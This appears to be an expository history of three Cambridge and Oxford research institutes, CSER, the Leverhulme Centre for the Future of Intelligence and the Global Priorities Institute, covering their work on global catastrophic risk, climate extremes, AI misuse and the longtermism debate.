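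CSER helped to organise workshops at the Vatican on sustainability and climate change, which it counts among its successes. It says they contributed to the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment. The encyclical came out a few months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work, so the credit must go mostly to the centre's senior members and their contacts.

### Looking for shared weaknesses

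Early researchers on existential risk usually studied one cause at a time. They picked a trigger, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, traced the steps from there to human extinction, and looked for a step they could block. SJ Beard, who works at CSER, and Émile Torres call this the "etiological approach". In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), they point out that it works only if there are few routes to the disaster and they are simple enough to model.

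In 2018 a group at CSER proposed another way to sort the risks. Shahar Avin, one of the three researchers hired in 2015, worked on it with an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a conservation biologist, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees. Beard and Torres describe the scheme in some detail. Avin's group broke every global catastrophe down into three parts:

- a critical system that fails, at one of seven levels that run from basic physical conditions up through cells and ecosystems to social and technical systems such as food and health care
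- a mechanism that spreads the damage round the world, which may be natural (dust in the air), a human network, or something that copies itself, like a virus
- a failure to prevent or limit the harm, by individuals, between people, within institutions or beyond them.

Suppose a very large volcano erupts. Debris in the upper air blocks sunlight, harvests fail on several continents, and governments hoard grain they could have shared. The critical system is food, the damage spreads through the air, and the failure is one of coordination. A nuclear war that set cities on fire would fall into almost the same categories in this scheme, because the smoke would also block sunlight. Volcano researchers and nuclear war researchers might never read each other's papers, but emergency food supplies would help in both cases.

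That is a real improvement on a list of separate threats. But the scheme doesn't estimate how likely anything is, and it is very broad. Its seven levels, three kinds of spread and four levels of failure make 84 combinations before a researcher considers particular components. It is more useful for noticing what different disasters have in common than for deciding which to work on first.

### Asking a room full of specialists

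CSER also relied on outside experts more than FHI usually did. It used horizon scans, in which specialists propose developments that few people outside their field have noticed, then compare and discuss them to produce a short list. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of one such scan. Bonnie Wintle, the ecologist in Avin's group, led a team of 29 authors from universities, companies and policy institutes, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and FHI's Eric Drexler.

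Three years later CSER organised another scan with a larger group. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) had 36 authors, who came from places as varied as a centre for tropical livestock genetics, a department of peace studies and an American biosecurity firm. Cassidy Nelson, of FHI's biotechnology team, also took part.

A horizon scan is a very different kind of research from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument about particle accelerators. Readers can check that argument line by line, but with a scan they have to trust that the right people took part and didn't simply list their own interests. However, a scan can collect information that philosophers couldn't get by reasoning alone, such as what plant scientists expect to be able to do in five years. A biologist who has helped write the list may also keep paying attention to the risks.

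### The worst cases of climate change

CSER probably departed furthest from Oxford's priorities in its work on climate change. Effective altruists had tended to rank climate change below AI, partly because so many people were already working on it. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replied in effect that few of those people were studying its worst outcomes. Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, wrote the paper with ten co-authors, most of whom were climate and earth scientists and one of whom came from FHI.

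"Climate Endgame" cites a text analysis of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, which found that warming of 3 °C or more gets less coverage than its likelihood would justify. The paper attributes this partly to the international targets of 1.5 and 2 °C, which directed research towards lower temperatures, and partly to climate scientists' habit of avoiding dramatic claims.

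Most of the paper reviews existing evidence, but it includes a new calculation. The group used nine climate models under a medium-high emissions scenario to work out where the average annual temperature would exceed 29 °C, then combined the result with a population forecast. Such places now cover 0.8 per cent of the Earth's land surface, and about 30 million people live in them. By around 2070, about 2 billion people would live in places that hot. The group then compared the hot areas with an index of fragile states, and marked the capitals of countries with nuclear weapons and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. Many of the hottest places are in already unstable countries.

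The 2 billion figure is the number of people exposed to extreme heat, not a forecast of deaths, and it assumes fairly high population growth. Kemp and colleagues want others to investigate how that exposure could lead to a global catastrophe. Their proposed agenda has four questions, about mass extinctions, how climate change could kill or sicken people on a huge scale, how one crisis might set off others such as wars or financial crashes, and how to combine all this with other global dangers. They also raise latent risk, which is harmless under some conditions and dangerous under others. For example, a hotter world might be liveable in ordinary times but make it impossible to recover from a nuclear war. Someone who accepted Bostrom's definition of existential risk would have good reason to care about that possibility.

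The group itself defines global catastrophic risk numerically, as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, with severe disruption to systems such as food, within a given period of years or decades. It avoids the usual wording about lost potential, which it calls "deeply ambiguous." It admits that its threshold is partly arbitrary, but the threshold lets two people check whether they are talking about the same thing.

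Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such scenarios but disputed that scientists neglect them. They argued that the IPCC and the wider public debate already give too much weight to catastrophic futures, such as the IPCC's highest emissions pathway. In the title of their *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) restated their position that these risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, thought the agenda necessary but worried that it could make people feel hopeless and do nothing. They wanted research that involves the affected communities in finding solutions.

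Burgess's group has a point that predictions of doom are common in public debate, but people can talk about a disaster constantly without anyone having studied how it would happen. The figure of 2 billion comes from a lower emissions pathway, although the comparison with fragile states also used the highest one. The probabilities are still hard to estimate. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the IPCC has narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C, which suggests that the worst scenarios are less likely than researchers had feared. It also warns that thawing permafrost and other feedbacks remain very uncertain, and that nobody has ruled out some extreme possibilities.

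### A separate centre for AI

While CSER was hiring its first researchers, Ó hÉigeartaigh was developing a proposal for a centre on AI. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and in December 2015 it awarded Cambridge a ten-year grant. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explains that the proposal came out of CSER and CRASSH, the humanities centre that hosted CSER, but that the new centre would stand alone. Price became its academic director. Cambridge University Department of Engineering's *The future of intelligence* quotes him as saying that nobody could have put together such an ambitious bid, across four universities and many disciplines, without CRASSH.

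CFI built on CSER's work on the dangers of advanced AI and set it "in a broader context", as Ó hÉigeartaigh put it, that included different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons. This wider scope may also explain why the founders wanted a second centre, since a lawyer who studies biased algorithms or a scholar of science fiction has no obvious reason to join an institute for existential risk. With AI in a centre of its own, CSER could also give more attention to volcanoes, crops and disease.

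CFI also had a new structure. Cambridge led it, with partner groups, called spokes, at three other universities. Bostrom headed the spoke at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at the University of California, Berkeley. CSER had at first relied on the reputations of the famous scientists on its advisory board, whereas CFI made AI researchers, Shanahan and Russell, partners in the research.

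Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* best describes how this worked after the launch in October 2016. The centre had ten projects, each with an academic leader and most with at least one postdoctoral researcher. Most also involved more than one institution or had other outside partners. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, because each was also meant to draw researchers from other fields into work on AI. So the spokes took part mainly through shared projects, although he does not say how they divided the work.

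The arrangement also gave Oxford a way to expand. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would let FHI "significantly further scale up our own research". The two universities already had another joint venture, the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. CFI therefore made an existing partnership larger and more formal, with FHI as one of four partners.

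### Present harms and distant ones

In its AI work, FHI had reasoned backwards from superintelligence. CFI's founders put long-term safety at the centre of their plan but also took on existing problems, and several of the first projects served both purposes. One aimed to make machine learning systems fair and understandable. People refused a loan by a bank's software already need an explanation, and engineers will later need something similar to check whether far more capable systems are pursuing the right goals. Other projects covered democracy, the stories people tell about intelligent machines, and how to align AI with human values.

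By September 2025, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had grouped its research into five programmes. One of them, Kinds of Intelligence, compares machines with humans and other animals. In 2019 CFI ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI systems attempted tests that researchers normally give to animals. A later project by the Kinds of Intelligence team compares how animals and machines handle object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A score alone is weak evidence of what a system understands, because an animal or a program may find hidden food by following a simple rule that happens to work in that room. The experimenter therefore has to vary the task until the rule would fail.

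The same team has written software that uses n-grams, or short runs of words, to help explain why language models do well or badly on cognitive tasks. If certain phrases predict which questions a model gets right, the model may be responding to the wording more than to the problem. This careful, rather slow science is very different from the arguments in *Superintelligence*, but anyone who talks about machines surpassing human intelligence needs some way to measure intelligence.

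Researchers in CFI's AI: Narratives and Justice programme study how people in different societies imagine AI and who gains or loses as a result. In April 2023 CFI held a conference in Cambridge on how different cultures approach the ethics of AI. The *Resources* page collects the proceedings and offers a toolkit to help journalists write about AI without repeating misleading stories. The programme could easily study the story of a machine that turns on its makers, which FHI helped to make respectable. CFI thus had room both for researchers who feared that outcome and for others who might ask why people find the story so gripping.

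Kinds of Intelligence is easier for outsiders to judge than the toolkit for journalists, because other scientists can run its tests. The toolkit succeeds only if newspapers change what they print, and those changes are much harder to trace to Cambridge.

### Oxford and Cambridge on the misuse of AI

The clearest product of cooperation between the two universities was a long report, published in February 2018, on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. FHI's Miles Brundage and CSER's Avin were the lead authors. The report grew out of a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier with specialists in cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Of its 26 authors, seven worked at FHI, four at CSER and three at OpenAI. One of the CSER authors, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also belonged to CFI.

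*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, which was a marked change of time scale for FHI. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between rival developers, and discusses smarter-than-human AI only briefly.

The group expected AI to make existing attacks easier, to make new ones possible, and to change what a typical attack looks like. One example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Tailored messages fool more people than mass mailings, but they take time to write, so attackers have to choose between reaching many victims and being convincing. With a program that can research victims and write the messages, attackers could do both. The report applies similar reasoning to physical attacks, such as swarms of small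 drones, and to political ones, such as automated propaganda and surveillance.

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should consider misuse when they choose and promote their work, the AI field should adopt good practices from computer security, and a wider range of experts should join the discussion. They also suggested studying some departures from the open culture of AI research, such as assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, or letting people use a system remotely while keeping its code private. The companies with the most capable models now commonly provide this kind of remote access, though they also have commercial reasons for doing so.

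The report's arguments don't depend on any view about posthumans or the value of the distant future, so a police officer could agree with most of it. Some of the people who wrote it had spent years on much stranger questions. CSER's habit of working with outside specialists and FHI's long practice in thinking about technology that did not yet exist probably both helped.

### The dispute over method

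Researchers at the institutes worked together without always sharing the same assumptions. In 2021 Carla Cremer, then at FHI, and Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a sharp critique of the field that both their institutes had helped to create. They argued that most of the field rested on a "techno-utopian approach" made up of three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, which Bostrom had supported since the 1990s. The second is total utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, including by bringing more happy people into existence. The third is strong longtermism, the view that in some situations the effects on the far future should decide what we do.

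Cremer and Kemp traced the approach to Bostrom's early papers, and thought that alternative frameworks, including the one by Avin's group, had been little used. By May 2021, the two Bostrom papers that define existential risk had 1,046 citations, while the Avin group's 2018 paper, which classifies risks differently, had 24. The gap is very large, though the comparison is unfair to the newer paper, as Cremer and Kemp more or less concede.

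Cremer and Kemp's best argument concerns definitions. Bostrom's 2013 typology counts a permanent halt in technological progress as an existential catastrophe. If people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but never developed much new technology, the typology would put their history in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would find that very odd.

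Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* had offered a more neutral wording, defining an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to think about what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. They accept that extinction would ruin almost any future worth wanting, but people with different values will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in a stagnant or tightly controlled society.

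So they propose separating risk analysis from ethics. Scientists can study how likely a catastrophe is, and how likely it is to end in extinction, without settling the ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and what kind of society would be good. *Climate Endgame* later largely followed this approach.

Cremer and Kemp also object to the way the field uses expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Take Bostrom's figure of $10^{54}$ possible future years of life and allow only a 1 per cent chance that it is right. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-20}$, would then be worth

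$$0.01 \times 10^{54} \times 10^{-20} = 10^{32}$$

years of life. Everyone now alive has fewer than $10^{12}$ years left between them. With numbers like these, almost any action that might slightly reduce the risk seems to outweigh almost any harm to living people, and nobody can measure a change in probability that small. Philosophers know the problem as Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary stranger who asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the price. Defenders of work on AI usually answer that they don't need such tiny probabilities, since they think the danger this century is substantial. Cremer and Kemp reply that this merely avoids the difficulty in one case.

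Cremer and Kemp also worried that research on existential risk could itself do harm. If people believe that extinction is at stake, they may accept emergency powers they would otherwise refuse. Their main example was a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered constant worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let small groups destroy civilisation. They asked why researchers so rarely proposed simply stopping a dangerous technology, and cited the 1976 treaty against military weather modification as evidence that states can do so. They recommended bringing a wider range of people into the field and putting its policy proposals before citizens' assemblies.

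### Replies, and a history in three waves

Almost two dozen people reviewed the paper before it came out. Some told Cremer and Kemp that there was no techno-utopian approach, or that it did not dominate the field, and that the community already had diverse views and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer and Kemp, some of the same people tried to stop publication because they feared offending funders. Others helped improve the arguments, and after publication one reader publicly offered to fund further criticism of longtermism.

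Cremer and Kemp call the approach an ideal type, a simplified pattern that individual thinkers match to different degrees. The pattern is easy to recognise in Bostrom's early papers, so the reply that no such approach exists is not very convincing. But an ideal type also makes it easy for a critic to hold one writer's conclusions against another who never drew them. For example, a researcher at FHI or elsewhere could work on preventing pandemics while rejecting transhumanism.

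Their case for democracy is weaker than their case about definitions. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are a smaller group still. That is a reason for caution, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. Future generations, who could have the most to lose, cannot sit in a citizens' assembly. It is also unclear whether the public judges technological risk well. Cremer and Kemp see public resistance to genetically modified crops and nuclear power as healthy caution, but others see it as a harmful mistake.

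*An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* makes a milder and perhaps more useful complaint, that researchers often keep citing numbers from poor versions of a method when better versions exist. This complaint does not depend on one's view of utilitarianism. The paper judges methods for estimating these risks on their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, and their usefulness to policymakers or people with limited resources, and finds no single best method.

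Beard and Torres fit these disagreements into a history of the field up to 2020, which they divide into three "waves", each with its own values, definitions and methods. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk began the first, whose members wanted a technologically advanced future and feared anything that might prevent it. The second came with effective altruism after 2009. Its members cared less about transhumanism and more about expected value, and they chose problems that were important, neglected and tractable. Researchers in the third wave study how complex systems fail, pay more attention to the vulnerability of societies, and hold a variety of ethical views.

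One theme of the third wave is the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann's distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks. Sexy risks, such as an asteroid or a rogue AI, are sudden, easy to assign to a discipline, and flattering to human cleverness as either the cause or the solution. Soil erosion and the loss of fresh water are unsexy because they are slow and messy and result from ordinary people trying to make a living. Kuhlemann thought researchers had concentrated far too much on sexy risks.

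Beard and Torres say that the waves overlap, that one did not replace another, and that many researchers moved between them, so their account is not a history of Cambridge superseding Oxford. Beard works at CSER, and the account gives CSER's 2018 classification a prominent place. But its first example of third-wave thinking is a 2014 paper by Seth Baum, who founded an independent institute for catastrophic risk, and Itsuki Handoh, an earth system modeller. CSER had no research team at the time. Beard and Torres also include work by Cotton-Barratt and Sandberg at FHI, and count concern about malicious uses of AI among the newer interests. CSER gave the newer approach an institutional base and some of its practitioners steady jobs, but Beard and Torres estimate that a large share of the field's researchers, possibly a clear majority, were still effective altruists with longtermist views in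 2020.

### The two agendas in 2025 and 2026

CSER has since treated the criticism as part of its subject. When Beard and Tom Hobson edited *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024, they opened it with the history of the three waves, followed by Cremer and Kemp's paper. The vocabulary has also been changing. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023), written by Beard, Kemp and a dozen others, including a member of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, leaves the word "existential" out of its title. In early 2025 CSER still described itself as a centre for existential risk, but it gave its aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". That aim does not mention humanity's unrealised potential, which is central to Bostrom's definition.

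The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) has continued to study both the long-term development of AI and its present effects. Of its five programmes in September 2025, the closest to FHI's old concerns was AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. It focused on how to make the long-term development of AI demonstrably safe. AI: Trust and Society examined how existing AI systems affect fairness, accountability and democracy, and AI: Innovation & Praxis dealt with creative work and practical tools.

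According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the centre announced a four-day workshop on law-following AI for June 2026. Law-following AI is the idea that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. An agent built this way today would refuse to commit fraud for a customer. It is harder to know whether the same rule could restrain a much more capable system, or one working for the government that writes the laws. Lawyers and AI researchers would have to work on that question together.

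## How the Global Priorities Institute sought acceptance in philosophy and economics

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) stayed closer to FHI than either Cambridge centre did. It belonged to the same Oxford faculty, held some of its first seminars in FHI's rooms, and worked on several of FHI's favourite questions, such as how much the distant future should count. But its founders wanted the mainstream acceptance that FHI had mostly done without, so they set out to persuade philosophers and economists with work that their journals would publish.

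### From policy advice to an academic institute

The Global Priorities Project, an earlier joint venture between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, had aimed more at governments than at professors. It began in 2014 and merged back into the Centre in 2016, according to a timeline reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its research, said in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014) that the project would try several kinds of work and keep whatever seemed most valuable. He expected mostly to research how to set priorities, and to make recommendations.

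The people involved were already giving policy advice through other organisations. Bowerman reported on FHI's website that the Centre for Effective Altruism had generated hundreds of policy options in a year and held many meetings with British politicians, advisers and civil servants. Ord, Beckstead and Cotton-Barratt did much of this work with William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and another founder of effective altruism. The Global Priorities Project later organised a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry, which led to a report on existential risk and diplomacy.

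Michelle Hutchinson, who set up GPI with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, came from the same circle. She had run Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, and had an Oxford doctorate in applied ethics. In the podcast interview *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017), she said that effective altruists usually needed research quickly because they were deciding where to give now. She said that academics worked more slowly, but that they included many of the world's brightest people and the movement was missing out on them. She hoped GPI would be at least the beginnings of the movement's "academic wing".

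Hutchinson also drew a warning from cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Both attracted press attention early on and then failed to grow much. She thought one reason was that their enthusiasts had dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. Effective altruists could easily irritate people in the same way, by winning attention and money for quick answers to problems that others had studied for decades. FHI had been more open to such outsiders, and employed Eric Drexler, whom Sandberg calls the father of nanotechnology, for more than twelve years.

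In December 2017 GPI had a director, Greaves, and one researcher, MacAskill, with a second, Andreas Mogensen, about to start. The University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018) announced the opening on 6 April 2018 and thanked three donors. GPI's first advertised research fellowships were for philosophers and lasted four years, while FHI usually offered two or three years.

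Greaves had already made a career in one of the more technical parts of philosophy, working on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement happens on some branch of the universe, and she studied what probability could mean if that is true. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*, that she had come to feel she was just ticking the boxes of an academic career. She went back to the practical questions that had first drawn her to philosophy.

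### Turning a movement's beliefs into research questions

Greaves and MacAskill published GPI's first research agenda several months before the institute officially opened. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017) stated that part of GPI's mission was "to gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA [effective altruism] throughout academia". Greaves and MacAskill particularly wanted research that defended or criticised beliefs that were common in the movement but that nobody had defended rigorously.

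Fourteen months later, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill et al., 2019) stated GPI's mission without mentioning effective altruism. The institute would now conduct and promote foundational academic research on how to do good most effectively. The introduction still praised the movement, but the rest of the document was much easier for an outsider to use. It labelled each question with its specialisms, such as population ethics or the economics of discounting, and listed academic literature separately from informal discussion. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the size of the future therefore went into one list and a lecture he gave in 2014 went into the other.

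The new agenda was also narrower. Animal welfare had been one of the main topics in 2017, but in 2019 it moved to an appendix of subjects for later. Longtermism became the main focus for at least the next two years.

A narrow question in medical ethics shows how the method was meant to work. Effective altruists usually count all the effects of an action, direct and indirect. Medical ethicists generally think that a doctor should consider only the patient's own need, not whether the patient is a social worker or a corporate tax lawyer. Hutchinson mentioned this conflict in 2017 as something GPI might study. The 2019 agenda set it out with references to the medical ethics literature and to a manuscript by Mogensen, which appeared in the journal *Utilitas* the same year. FHI's members might have discussed the same problem informally without pursuing it further.

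Most papers first appeared in GPI's working paper series, where people could read and criticise them before a journal accepted them. Scholars outside GPI could also contribute to the series. From 2022, GPI wrote plain summaries of some papers for effective altruists and other readers outside academic philosophy.

The rest of the programme was meant to bring in people who had careers elsewhere. According to the Global Priorities Institute's closing page, it held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, one in philosophy for Derek Parfit and one in economics for Tony Atkinson. A summer fellowship introduced early-career researchers to the subject. GPI also ran a predoctoral programme for economists, whose alumni went on to Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT's Sloan School, Oxford, Toulouse and Zurich, with two each at Chicago and the London School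 of Economics. Without the total number of participants, these fourteen placements don't give a success rate. A young economist who wanted a conventional career could reasonably choose GPI, but choosing FHI would have been much stranger.

Economics was the harder discipline to win over. Researchers at Oxford have to belong to a faculty, and GPI was in the Philosophy faculty, but Hutchinson had already found that economists wanted to be in the economics department. She worried that GPI would look like "philosophy plus", so at first it concentrated on philosophy and economics and left psychology for later.

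Greaves was director until 2022. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, later took over. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote that GPI's economists had worked mainly on theory and that she wanted more research that tested ideas against data. She had once gathered estimates of the effects of bednets, deworming drugs and cash payments to find out which worked best, but the results varied too much from place to place for her to tell. If effects are that hard to predict in a well-studied field, she argued, they are probably harder to predict in others.

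Vivalt also wanted to expand into psychology, and by November 2024 psychology was one of GPI's three core research areas. The Global Priorities Institute (2024) then replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. Specialists would find the separate agendas easier to recognise, but GPI had originally hoped to bring the disciplines together.

### The case for strong longtermism

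GPI's best-known paper, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), is a rewritten version of a 2019 working paper. It defends the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, defined as starting roughly a hundred years from now. Greaves and MacAskill apply this view to the decisions they consider most important: how a society or a person should spend money when any cause is allowed, and which career to choose.

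Greaves and MacAskill start with insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark for roughly the most good that $100 can do in the near future. The nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives a century for 10,000 centuries, the total is $10^{14}$. It would be far larger if people settled other planets or created conscious computer programs. They weight each possible population by its probability, so even a small chance of a huge one dominates the average. They think any reasonable estimate is at least $10^{24}$, but they repeat their calculations with $10^{18}$ and $10^{14}$ for readers who distrust the more speculative scenarios.

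Greaves and MacAskill accept that our influence on the future often fades, even if that future is enormous. So they look for persistent states, which are conditions that last a very long time once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction therefore has an expected benefit for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted.

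The value of $100 is then the reduction in risk it buys multiplied by the expected number of future lives. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by one in 100,000, or by $10^{-12}$ for each $100. On the smallest estimate of the future,

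$$10^{-12} \times 10^{14} = 100$$

so each $100 does as much good as saving a hundred lives. They make similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved or added if $10^{24}$ are to come | If $10^{18}$ | If $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-future effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
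| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate, in the last column, AI is the only one of these causes still open to donors that does better than bednets, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on how much good AI safety work does. They took the risk from surveys in which experts typically gave 1 to 10 per cent, lowered it to be cautious, and estimated the effect of spending themselves. Someone who doubts both space settlement and the AI figures could resist the conclusion without rejecting any of the ethics. Greaves and MacAskill would reply that society could still pay for research into better options, or save the money until it finds one.

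Other objections concern the ethics and the decision theory. Thornley's *Summary*, one of GPI's plain-language guides, describes an objection similar to Pascal's mugging but less extreme: it may be fanatical to spend $1 billion on a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections. They tentatively reply that refusing ever to act on tiny probabilities also has implausible consequences. Like other defenders of work on AI, they also suggest that the probabilities here may not be so tiny.

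They also have to argue from what would be best to what people ought to do. They claim that people should take an action if it would do far more good than the alternatives, requires little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule. Mogensen had already attacked an earlier version of this step in *Staking our future* (2019), partly by appealing to the non-identity problem. Actions that change the distant future also change who will be born, so the people who live in a worse future usually can't complain that a different choice would have made them better off. He thought one could plausibly deny that any sound argument leads from the value of such actions to a duty to perform them.

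### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, who also worked at GPI, criticised a different part of the argument. His paper, *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad, 2021), came out in the same series and the same month as the new version of Greaves and MacAskill's. Thorstad accepted that the long-term effects of an action can sometimes outweigh all the short-term effects of the alternatives, but he gave three reasons to doubt that this happens often.

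The first is that large effects may be very unlikely. Suppose an effect ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. Then it adds only a tenth as much to the expected value, and astronomically large effects hardly matter. Thorstad supports this with research on how long the effects of historical events last. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists have found some longer-lasting effects, such as damage to social trust from the African slave trade, but Thorstad thinks these are rare and often disputed.

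His second reason is that possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed history, but nobody can yet say whether it was for the better. When evidence about the distant future is weak, a careful forecaster should give good and bad surprises similar weight.

The third reason is that people can choose only among the options they know about. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on exactly the right day, might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor with $5,000 has no idea who they are. She is choosing between half a dozen well-known charities, and probably none of them has long-term effects that outweigh everything else. Thorstad took the example of childhood blindness from Beckstead, who had suggested that the long-run benefits of preventing it might be greater than the benefit of being able to see.

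Thorstad thinks that NASA's asteroid survey largely escapes all three problems. Extinction lasts, astronomers can predict orbits a long way ahead, and Congress already knew what it could buy. But he seems to have made a mistake when he put the cost at about $7 per future life on his lowest estimate of the future, $10^{13}$ lives. He assumes that a large asteroid hits the Earth once in 6,000 centuries, and that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The survey cost $70 million, so the cost should be

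$$\frac{\$70\text{ million}}{10^{13} \times \frac{1}{6000} \times 10^{-6}} \approx \$42{,}000$$

per life, about ten times what bednets cost. The $7 figure appears to leave out the 1 in 6,000. His conclusion survives on larger estimates, since a future a hundred times bigger brings the cost down to $420, but even his best example depends on how many people one expects.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Greaves and MacAskill had limited their claim to the most important decisions, and Thorstad was mainly attacking attempts to extend it to everyday charity and beyond. Asteroids are a good case for Thorstad because the physics is well understood and there is a long record of successful prediction. His paper does not discuss AI, but both features are missing from Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, which they rely on most when they assume a small future population. Greaves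 later examined the question of scope with a former GPI colleague in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023).

In December 2023 GPI posted a summary of Thorstad's objections, Harris's *Summary* (2023), on the main online forum for effective altruists. An institute that existed only to promote longtermism would probably not have done so. Still, Thorstad and Greaves weighed probabilities and consequences in much the same way and disagreed about the results, so GPI was more independent of the movement's conclusions than of its way of asking questions.

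### What the journals accepted

In philosophy, GPI largely succeeded. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the discipline's most selective journals. The closing page lists forty papers on the ethics of future generations, some of them by outsiders. Twenty-six were published or forthcoming in journals or books, and fourteen were still working papers or technical reports.

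Greaves and MacAskill's paper on strong longtermism never came out in a journal. After six years it became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a peer-reviewed collection that Greaves co-edited. Thorstad published his reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, and two more critical papers on existential risk in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Greaves and MacAskill may not have needed a journal, since their paper was already well known, so this difference is weak evidence that referees preferred the critics. But GPI had clearly made longtermism respectable enough that philosophers could advance their careers by criticising it.

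GPI's closing page includes economics papers in *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, three of the most prestigious journals in the field, but no member of GPI's staff wrote or co-wrote any of them. The papers came from affiliates with posts elsewhere and from outsiders who had contributed to the working paper series. Staff did publish in good specialist journals. Vivalt's study of how far results carry over from one place to another also appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, but she had begun that research years before she came to Oxford.

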